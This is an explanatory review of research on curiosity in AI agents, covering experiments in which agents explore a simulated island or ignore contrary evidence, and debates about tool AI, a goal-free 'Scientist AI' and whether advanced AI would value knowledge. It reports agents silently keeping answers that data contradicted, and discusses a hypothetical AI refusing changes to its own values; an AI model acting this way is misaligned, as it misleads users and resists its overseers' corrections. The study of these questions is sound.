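Agents show less of this habit in longer scientific work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. In 68% of the runs analysed for reasoning, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. Refuting evidence led the agent to revise a belief in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, assigned the labels behind these figures. Some of the unused evidence may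 be harmless, since agents left evidence unused more often in routine procedures (82%) than in work that required testing hypotheses (60%).

### When the data contradict what the model knows

Newer models can also fail to act on surprising evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, and data they could use to work out the answers. Zhang and Li then altered the data, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or making the data support a different one.

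In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". The table shows results for three of the models.

| | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed the reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |

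An agent can reasonably keep an answer that new data contradict. Suppose it is 98% sure of a well-established result, and the new data are ten times as likely if a different answer is true. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 83%, so it should keep its answer but report the conflict. In most of the runs where agents kept the original answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict. Yet they seem to have noticed something, because only 13% of these runs included a claim that the data fully supported the answer.

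The agents could probably weigh evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, when given the problem explicitly, modern reasoning models calculate Bayesian updates exactly. Zhang and Li tested another explanation, that the agents' knowledge of biology competed with the data. They replaced gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed. These agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs with the codes, up from 58% with the names.

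## What do agents do when no one gives them a task?

The language-model agents in the last section all had a task, so any information they gathered could have been a means of completing it. Without a task, an agent that seeks information only to finish its work would have little reason to explore and might stop.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues tested this in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) by leaving agents alone on a small simulated island with no score and no task to complete. The island had raised platforms, including a high point called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a text description of every object and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things.

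In the main experiment, thirteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on their own copy of the same island. Every hour, the researchers restored the island to its starting state and cleared each agent's context. Each agent kept only its files, which included a log of what it had done and a list of facts and techniques.

The agents stacked towers, threw cubes at the ring as if playing basketball, and laid out letters and constellations on the ground. Eight of the thirteen climbed the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its thirtieth. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Another lost the ring in the sea and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Agents sometimes rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

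### Experiments that no one had set

One agent had measured how high a block rose when the agent threw it straight up while standing still. In its sixth hour, the agent tried the same throw while jumping. It expected the block to reach about 26, but the block reached 32. The agent measured its jump again, which corrected a number in its notes but did not explain the extra height.

It then guessed that a thrown object inherits some of the thrower's velocity, and tested this by throwing the block while falling. If only the height of release mattered, the block should still have gone higher than in the standing throw, but if it inherited velocity, the fall should have reduced how high it went.

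| Throw | Highest point of the block |
|---|---|
| Standing | 19.55 |
| While rising | 32.24 |
| While falling | 16.27 |

The guess was right. The simulator calculated the velocity of a thrown object as:

v_object = s · d + 6 · u + 0.35 · v_body

Here *s* is the speed of the throw, *d* is its direction, *u* points straight up, and v_body is the thrower's own velocity. The agent had discovered the last term, but not its size. Cloos and colleagues did not know about this term, because an AI coding tool had added it while writing the simulator. Six of the thirteen agents found the effect.

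This agent made a prediction, chose a test that could distinguish between two explanations, and saved the result for later use, which covers much of what Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent. But Cloos and colleagues picked the episode as an illustration, and the agents' reasoning was not always this good. The same agent later called a delay of 0.10 seconds between jumping and throwing "OPTIMAL", although it had tried nothing shorter. In another case, an agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island had no aerodynamics.

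A second episode bears more directly on whether an agent keeps testing a plausible answer. In its 22nd hour, an agent tried to juggle two blocks and recorded ten successful rounds out of ten. It wrote in its notes that it had solved the problem and built a monument to the achievement. It then tried fifty rounds to see whether a hidden fault would appear, and all fifty succeeded in 2.4 seconds.

A throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It logged that the fifty rounds were not real juggling and corrected its instructions. With a longer wait between rounds, it then completed ten real ones in 30.7 seconds. Nobody had asked for the longer test, and the agent received no reward for finding its mistake.

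### Did exploring make the agents more capable?

Cloos and colleagues then gave the experienced agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents. Both groups used the same model weights and differed only in their memory files. The new agents' files contained just the original instructions.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
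| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar | Similar |

The first goal depends on a hidden feature of the island. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more cubes, and almost all the experienced agents had discovered this. On the last goal, the new agents may have learned what they needed during the hour itself.

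The researchers also tested whether the knowledge in the memory files caused the improvement by deleting some of it. They removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. The agent's tower count fell from six to two, and its other scores did not change. They also deleted another agent's notes on throwing during a jump. That agent then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it put more objects there when that was the goal, apparently because it went back to carrying them up. This is good evidence that the skills depended on the written notes, though the researchers edited the files of only three agents.

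The comparison does not show that free exploration is an efficient way to learn, because no agents spent the thirty hours practising the four goals instead. New agents could also make discoveries while working on a goal. One of them built two towers and reported that this was the maximum possible with twelve cubes. It kept exploring, fetched the rock, and noticed an extra cube. It guessed that the rock had produced the cube, threw the rock again to check, and eventually built five towers.

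Once that agent had built what it believed was the maximum, it had no reason to keep looking, given that belief. Further exploration was useful because the agent was wrong about the maximum. A curiosity drive can help in such cases, as Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein argue it does for people. The agent also followed up something unexpected, which the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

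### False beliefs that persisted

On the tallest-tower goal, two of the experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any new agent's. Cloos and colleagues traced part of this decline to false entries in the agents' notes. One agent had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers deleted this entry, the agent built significantly taller towers.

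The agent that spent its time drawing had recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing, and added the advice "Climbing is a dead end". It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, or in the later tests. The other twelve agents learned to jump onto platforms.

An agent that is certain jumping doesn't work expects to learn nothing from another jump, so it has no reason to try one. A drive to explore can overcome this only if it sometimes leads the agent to retry things it thinks it has settled. This happened on the island, where one agent had noted as a fact that the rock could not be placed on the ground, but tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It then used the rock as a step to reach the Spire.

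The memory file included instructions for agents to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false. These instructions could not help the agent that had given up on jumping, because it never looked for evidence against its belief.

### How much of the curiosity was prompted?

The agents had no task, but each agent in the main runs had a file that described it as loving to explore and learn, and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Agents often ended their turn as though they had finished. Each time, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

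Cloos and colleagues tested how much the description mattered by running five more agents without it and with much shorter instructions. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, which is fairly good evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 did not need to be told it was curious. But they measured range with a fixed list of 20 activities, so they could have missed differences in how long or how carefully the agents explored.

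The five agents still received the automatic replies and memory templates from the original prompting. The templates told them to mark unverified ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, so even in these runs the agents' scientific habits may come partly from the instructions.

The description was not enough to make every model explore widely. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 received the full curiosity text but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files. An AI judge searched the records for episodes of play, such as inventing a rule or a pretend use for an object, and found about 38 per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT-5.5 agent.

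Each company's model ran in that company's coding software, with its default instructions, so the model may not explain the whole difference. A comparison within Anthropic's software avoids this problem. Over ten hours, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on measures of play as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even this gap may partly reflect ability, since an agent that can't work out how to climb has fewer things to try.

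The effect of the automatic replies is harder to judge because every run had them. An agent with a strong curiosity drive might not need someone to tell it to continue. But developers train these models to finish an answer and wait for the user, so ending a turn does not show that a model has lost interest. Cloos and colleagues also found that agents became less active after a few hours without a reset, and often ended up idle. This could be due to a weak drive or to the trouble models have with very long contexts. Runs in which an agent could stop for good, without a reply, would help to separate these possibilities.

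### Other agents left to themselves

A year before the island experiment, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, but no world to explore (*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*). Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its final message in one cycle became a private note to itself for the next. In the prompt, Szeider told the agent it could do what it wanted, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration".

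Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm based on the way ants follow scent trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the program in its reasoning, since it had no way to run code.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes first instead, and then changed the experiment to predict broader types of action.
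- In seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

In every run, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy. Szeider treats this consistency as a stable feature of each model, but each model had only three runs, and sampling randomness was set close to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike. The agents also had almost nothing outside themselves to observe, so their behavior is better evidence of which topics these models turn to than of whether they would investigate an unfamiliar environment.

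In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent files to explore and required it to set itself a task at the start of each run. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. It looked through the files only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

The agent chose standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and several programs for finding perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common in the text that models learn from. Some of the repetition occurred because the agent sometimes failed to record a finished task and then set it again. Its tasks became more varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, what it did and the result.

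The difference between this agent and the ones on the island suggests that a stronger model, a richer environment and better notes all help. The experiments differed in all three, so they can't show which matters most.

### Asking models whether they are curious

Psychologists often measure curiosity with questionnaires. In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a 24-statement questionnaire to nine language models, including GPT-4o and several small open models. The models rated statements such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn" from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 7 (completely describes me). The table shows average ratings for some of the models on three of the questionnaire's six scales, with figures for people from an earlier study.

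| | Enjoys exploring | Is bothered by unsolved problems | Seeks thrills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 4.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 4.18 |
| People | 5.03 | 4.54 | 4.93 |

A model can describe itself as curious without behaving that way, so the researchers also adapted three behavioural experiments. In the first, the model filled in the missing letters of a word and could then ask to see the answer. In the second, it imagined being in a submarine and chose between a window with a known fish outside and one with a less predictable view. In the third, it chatted with a simulated stranger while the researchers counted its questions.

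The two methods gave broadly similar results, with the models scoring high on seeking information and low on seeking thrills. In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Jiang and colleagues reported that models asked to see the missing-letter answers in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 37.8% for people. Every model chose the unpredictable window less often than people did.

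The agreement is much weaker for individual models. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated itself highly on interest in other people, but asked the stranger slightly fewer questions than people typically do. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated itself lower than people rate themselves on one of the two social curiosity scales and about the same on the other, yet it asked more questions than people do. A questionnaire would therefore have been a poor way to predict which of these models was more inquisitive in conversation.

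The missing-letter game is also hard to interpret. The main text of the later paper describes the answer as free, but the prompt in its appendix includes a warning that the model would lose part of its bonus. A language model can't spend a bonus, so giving one up is much weaker evidence of curiosity than the sacrifices that monkeys and pigeons make for useless information. The prompt also included a statement that the model's answer might be wrong, and a model trained to be careful could have checked its answer for that reason.

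The models' answers to the questionnaire were unstable too. People tend to rate related statements consistently, but several models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. The ratings of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed substantially depending on whether the prompt told it to be a curious student or a human with no emotions.

The earlier version of the paper concluded that language models are generally more curious than people. The later version used the same questionnaire scores, but Wang and colleagues concluded that the models have no intrinsic trait of curiosity. They argued that the models reproduce patterns from human data and that safety training makes them cautious. The sensitivity to prompts supports the later conclusion. This evidence is less decisive for current models, which are far more capable than those in the study, and Claude Opus 4.7 explored the island about as widely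 without the curiosity text as with it.

### Imitation as a source of curiosity

Pretraining gives a model many examples of curious behaviour to imitate. Human writing includes lab notebooks, travel diaries, and long online discussions of why a program keeps crashing. A model that predicts such text well has learned what a curious person tends to do next. When the model becomes an agent, it may act the same way, especially if its prompt describes a curious character.

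Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for what the agents did when left alone. The activities on the island also fit this explanation, since nothing about twelve cubes and a ring requires an agent to play basketball or draw Orion.

A habit learned this way could still be a curiosity drive, but it might weaken when a prompt gives the model a different character to play. It could also fail where human writing offers few examples. Engländer and colleagues suggest that imitating experts may even teach agents to overlook surprises.

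Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't fully explain what their agents did, because the island was new and the agents learned things about it that improved their later performance. This argument is convincing about the knowledge, since the agents couldn't have learned about an accidental feature of that simulator from any text. But their inclination to experiment could still have come from human writing, just as a person can make real discoveries by copying the habits of scientists.

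Imitation does not reproduce human motivation exactly. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine a room of everyday objects and invent ways to pass the time there. They gave GPT-4o the same request, along with each person's scores on a questionnaire about values and thinking style. Mental and artistic activities made up 74% of the model's ideas. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's ideas but only 5% of the model's.

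Other people rated GPT-4o's ideas as more fun and more novel than the human ones. However, people who valued openness to change tended to invent more novel activities, and GPT-4o did not reproduce this pattern when given information about their values. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the motives and bodily experience behind human choices. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might imitate individual people better.

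Developers can also make a model more inquisitive on purpose. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite worked solutions to reasoning problems to include questions such as "What if" and "Why". They trained small models on these solutions, then trained them further, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. On a test of finding clues in a long passage, Llama 3 8B reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 48.3% after training on the original solutions and 52.7% after training on solutions that reconsidered earlier steps. The questioning model also wrote the longest answers, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the questions.

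That training taught a way of reasoning about assigned problems. A developer could use similar methods to give a model a broader character, by training it on examples of an inquisitive assistant or by rewarding answers that fit such a description. If companies do this to different degrees, it could explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the island. Cloos and colleagues did not investigate where the behaviour came from. Researchers could test whether character training contributed by running copies of the same model from before and after that training, provided the earlier copy could control a body well enough to explore.

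## How would a curious agent differ from a tool built for one task?

The agents on the island had no task, whereas many AI programs have one task and no way to look into anything else. For example, a hospital might use a classifier that takes in a chest scan, performs a fixed calculation and outputs the probability of pneumonia.

Suppose the classifier has read 10,000 scans and radiologists find that it misread 500. The hospital asks an agent to find out why. The agent sorts the errors by machine and finds that 300 of them come from one portable scanner, which took only 1,000 of the scans. The classifier therefore misreads 30% of that scanner's images and about 2% of the rest.

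The classifier may make more errors on the portable scanner's images because the scanner processes them differently, or because staff use it for the sickest patients, whose scans are harder to read. Collecting more of its scans won't show which explanation is right, because both predict more errors. The agent can instead apply the scanner's processing to images from other machines that the classifier has read correctly. If the processing causes the errors, the classifier should start to misread those images.

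| | Scan classifier | Agent investigating the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The designers, once | The hospital sets the main question and the agent chooses narrower ones |
| What ends the work? | The calculation is complete | The agent judges its explanation good enough, or runs out of time |
| Does it keep what it finds? | No, each scan leaves it unchanged | Yes, if it can write notes |
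| Who chooses the data? | Whoever submits the scans | Mostly the agent |
| Does information have value beyond the present task? | No | Yes, if the agent expects related tasks or has a curiosity drive |

An agent can do this whole investigation without being curious, because the hospital's question is enough reason to do it. A curiosity drive would show up mainly in the last row, for example if the agent went on to examine a faint stripe in the portable scanner's images that doesn't affect any reading.

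Some systems fall between a curious agent and a tool built for one task. In active learning, a training program requests labels for the scans on which the classifier is least certain. The system chooses its own data but does not choose the question it is trained to answer.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them, and the user decides whether to drive.

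Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's more exact version of the distinction between tools and agents. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given existing data. A tool then presents the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, with no motive to trick anyone.

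The distinction between a tool and an agent concerns what a system does after it calculates, whereas curiosity affects which data it has to calculate with. The hospital's existing records aren't enough to explain why the classifier fails, so a tool and an agent with only those records would be equally stuck. But running an experiment to get more data is also an action. A tool could recommend the processing test, and a person could run it and give the tool the result.

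A tool that makes recommendations depends on people to check them. Gwern points out that a tool's summary may leave out a drawback people would care about, and that users check less as they come to trust the tool.

### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. One is that people are slow. If human approval takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double its speed. The other is that people can become the weaker partner. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, players once added a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

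A system also learns more when it can choose its data, experiments and computations. A program learning to tell cats from dogs gains little from a 99th dog photo if it has seen only one cat. It already gets most examples right, so the useful ones are those near the boundary between categories or unlike any it has seen.

An agent that chooses its own data can need far fewer tests. Suppose a classifier fails on scans darker than some threshold on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs seven tests to locate the threshold to within one point. With scans of random darkness, it would typically need about 200. For a desired precision ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to log(1/ε) with chosen data and 1/ε with random data.

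Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act and just answer questions. This is true of an ideal agent, but a real one has to learn when acting helps. Gwern accepts that the argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn this and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration, and that training such systems can take much more computation.

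Gwern uses the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a system that moved beyond a fixed dataset. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those records.

These examples are good evidence that choosing data helps, but weaker evidence that the system that uses the knowledge must also choose the data. In active learning, a separate program can select the scans, and the classifier that the hospital receives may never select anything.

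### Learning as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) builds an alternative on the separation between learning and performance. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and people tend to assume that the two go together. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. This split is normal in AI, because each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software.

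In this model, an AI service does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Developing new services is itself a service, which other services can carry out together. A central developer collects experience from many copies, trains an improved version, tests it and distributes it.

To deal with misread scans, several hospitals could have their classifiers send disputed readings to a central store. One service would group the errors, another would propose explanations and tests, and a third would retrain the classifiers. The whole system would keep learning, although no part would have a goal beyond its own step.

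Drexler's view allows for curiosity as a training method. Developers can train agents with curiosity rewards in open-ended environments, then transfer the resulting skills to compact systems for particular tasks. The finished service would not need curiosity.

Pooling works best for problems that many users share. If only one hospital owns that model of portable scanner, the central store may hold too few cases to reveal the pattern. A chain of services may also miss a question that falls outside every service's task. A developer could add a service that looks for anomalies, but it would be hard to specify in advance which anomalies matter, and a service with a task broad enough to let it decide would resemble a curious agent.

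### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without goals of its own. It divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A classifier trained only to predict labels has no goal in this sense, but it does have a preference if its designers give one category twice the weight of another, as a hospital might do to avoid missing pneumonia.

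The Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories that explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system treats what people say as evidence. For example, if a radiologist wrote "pneumonia", its data would record that the radiologist wrote this, and the system would estimate whether the patient had pneumonia. The system has no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer.

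It can still help choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. The system forms competing theories from the existing data.
2. It predicts how each candidate experiment would turn out under each theory.
3. It proposes experiments, favouring those with high expected information gain.
4. People run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

In the hospital's case, suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and the processing test has a 90% chance of producing many errors if the processing is the cause and a 10% chance if the patients are. The test then gives 0.53 bits of information. Collecting more portable scans gives none if both explanations predict the same errors.

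The whole cycle does much of what Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent, because it predicts, selects informative experiments, updates on the results and keeps them. The predictor alone does not do this, since people carry out the experiments and it updates only when the data change.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training rule behind this design, under which no part of training may reward a predictor for the effects of its answers in the world. If developers later observe those effects, they can add them only to the dataset for a future training run. A separate filter withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

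They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that remains dangerous despite the filter:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

All possible predictors are grouped by how closely they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

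According to the paper, nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, but R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users by giving each of them 100 bad replies, and the predictor has to misjudge every reply as safe. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single false belief, such as that a certain kind of advice is harmless, could cause the same mistake in every conversation.

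The design also does not prevent anyone from building an agent around the predictor. As the 2025 paper explains, a program could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer and include the new observations in the next query. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, describes the system as a scientist rather than an agent, but lists agentic extensions as a current research direction. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio thinks the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Wiblin also reports that critics worry the approach may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast.

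### What developers have built

Karnofsky was right that developers can separate advice from action. A language model can suggest a command for a person to run, or the scaffold can run it immediately. But he also expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, whereas the leading companies have put great effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same reason for this as Gwern did, that users want agents.

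Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up less clearly. Language models acquired most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting text that they did not choose. Gwern notes in the essay how well GPT-3, an early model trained only this way, could imitate agents. Fixed data has therefore taken AI further than the essay's argument would suggest. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their actions, then improved their reasoning and, in some experiments, their exploration.

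Scientists are also handing over more of the research cycle to AI. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes emerging systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start the cycle again. The Scientist AI would leave the experiments to people, so it would be slower wherever human work was the bottleneck. Developers would have to value its safety enough to accept the delay.

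Drexler's account of learning describes current practice well. Companies usually release models with fixed weights and train their successors centrally. Rajasekaran's software-building system, with its separate planner, builder and evaluator, also resembles a set of services. Drexler's expectation of specialised abilities has been less accurate. He predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because developers would remove abilities that the task didn't need. Companies have instead found it worthwhile to sell one general model for very different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, answered isolated factual questions in one of the tests described earlier and planned long series of experiments in another.

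Whether a general model acts like the classifier or the agent depends mostly on how someone deploys it. If the hospital shows the model one scan, asks for a label and then clears its context, the model works as a bounded tool. The same model can investigate the portable scanner if the hospital gives it the scan archive, a way to run programs and a file for notes.

Access and memory do not guarantee that an agent will investigate well. The agents that ignored planted solutions had the tools to open them, and narrow training made one of them less attentive on familiar tasks. A hospital can turn a general model into a limited tool by restricting its access and memory, but to investigate well, a model also needs training in following up on what it finds.

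## Would an advanced AI want knowledge for its own sake, and would that be safe?

A hospital can train an agent to follow up odd findings without knowing what motive the training produces. Researchers disagree about whether a very advanced AI would want knowledge for its own sake or only as a means to other goals, and about whether either motive would make it safe.

### Curious behaviour without a love of knowledge

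Soares compares curiosity with survival. An AI that sets out to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it, so it can see a reason to stay out of the road even if it doesn't fear death. Similarly, an AI with difficult goals has a reason to notice what confuses it and investigate until it finds an explanation it can use. People do this out of curiosity, but an AI could do it because it had worked out that investigating helps it reach its goals. Soares accepts that an AI might develop something like a human drive, and argues only that its need to learn is not evidence that it will value knowledge as we do.

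Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They address the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery whose benefits are unforeseeable. Suppose you notice an odd patch of soil, dig there despite having no reason to think it matters, and find treasure. An agent that investigated only when it could name a benefit would not have dug.

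They answer that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. Suppose one odd patch of ground in 200 hides something worth 1,000 points. Digging then gains 5 points on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 3 points' worth of effort but not if it takes 10. The agent doesn't need to know what is buried there. It could always investigate strange noises but dig up odd patches only when that is easy, then adjust this rule as it sees the results.

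A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could improve its rules for seeking information much faster than evolution improved human curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long found it satisfying to explain lightning by an angry god, while students often find the far more useful mathematical explanation dull. They therefore think a superintelligence would most likely seek information by calculating its value.

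They also argue that an AI without a love of knowledge would not give itself one. Their example is an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It would decline to become curious because its future self would spend some resources on satisfying its curiosity, leaving fewer for cubes. It would decline even if it correctly predicted that it would enjoy being curious and never want to change back. They compare this with a person who opens car doors to get into cars and has no reason to take a drug that makes opening them delightful.

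The same reasoning would protect a love of knowledge that an AI already had. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might replace its curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation, and it might well do so if it saw the drive only as a means. But an AI that held knowledge as a final value would expect the replacement to leave it with less of what it wanted, and would refuse, just as the cube-maker refuses to become curious. This is a good reason to think an AI won't choose to acquire this value later, but training could already have instilled it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this possibility, writing that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did.

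### How training could instil the value

The series *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) built on learning methods like the brain's. In Byrnes's account, innate drives act as the brain's reward function, and all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from them directly or indirectly. Byrnes considers a curiosity drive one of the few that may be essential for general intelligence.

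An agent has to know a good deal before it can judge which information will be useful. At the start of training it knows almost nothing, so it can't work out which experiments would be useful. Byrnes therefore expects developers to write a curiosity drive into the reward function by hand, as some already do, alongside a reward for whatever they want the AI to achieve. Once the AI was intelligent enough to recognize when learning would help, they could probably switch the drive off without making the AI less capable.

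This is compatible with much of what Soares says, because Soares describes a finished mind and Byrnes describes how to train one. They would disagree only if the early curiosity drive had a permanent effect on the finished mind.

An advanced AI could come to want knowledge for its own sake because training reinforces behaviour, and more than one motive can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent meets 100 oddities in training, and 98 are worth investigating. An agent that calculates the value of each investigation will skip the other two, while one that simply likes finding things out will investigate all 100. If each wasted investigation loses 1 point, the second agent falls behind by only 2 points, and it may make up the difference by saving the effort of calculating. Training would then do little to favour the first agent. If the second agent later became able to plan, it might start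 making plans to gain knowledge for its own sake.

Human curiosity may have developed this way. Evolution favoured curious people because their discoveries helped them survive and reproduce, but many people also value discoveries that help with neither. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* gives the example of a child who loves dinosaurs.

Training can also work against such a value. If 50 of the 100 oddities were distractions, the agent that liked finding things out would lose 50 points, and training would favour the agent that calculates much more strongly. Switching off a curiosity reward has a weaker effect, because it only stops strengthening the tendency to explore. Further training will weaken that tendency only where exploring lowers the agent's remaining reward. A developer who wanted curious behaviour without a love of knowledge would therefore need to include many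 interesting but useless things later in training.

It is unclear how much this applies to language models. Byrnes thinks they are too different from brain-like AI for their behaviour to be much evidence about it. Language models learn a great deal from text before any reward training begins, so they have less need for a curiosity drive to get them started. But they may also have picked up human attitudes to knowledge from that text.

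### Paying for useless knowledge

Current evidence doesn't settle whether an advanced AI would want knowledge for its own sake. In the island study by Cloos and colleagues, agents experimented without being given a task, but they had no competing goal, so they never had to give anything up in order to learn. A more informative experiment would test whether an agent gives up progress toward a goal to gain knowledge it can't use.

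Suppose a code agent has one last repair to make, with a fixed amount of computing time, and the experimenter will delete its memory afterward. The agent notices a strange result in an unrelated program, and the experimenter offers to explain it if the agent gives up a tenth of its computing time. Giving up that time would make the repair less likely to succeed, so an agent that seeks information only for its task should refuse.

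If the agent gives something up for the knowledge, it may have a curiosity drive or hold knowledge as a final value. The table lists two further offers that could help tell these apart.

| | Instrumental information-seeking | Curiosity drive | Knowledge as a final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can buy an explanation it can't use | Refuses | Often pays | Pays if the price is low enough |
| The agent plans its allowance before anything odd has appeared | Saves nothing for useless questions | Saves nothing for useless questions | Saves some |
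| The experimenter offers to remove its interest in useless questions, which would improve its repairs | Has nothing to lose | May accept | Refuses, unless better repairs would bring it more knowledge |

The last row follows from the titanium-cube argument. An agent tries to preserve what it values, but it may be glad to lose an urge that interferes with those values, as a person might be glad to lose a craving for cigarettes.

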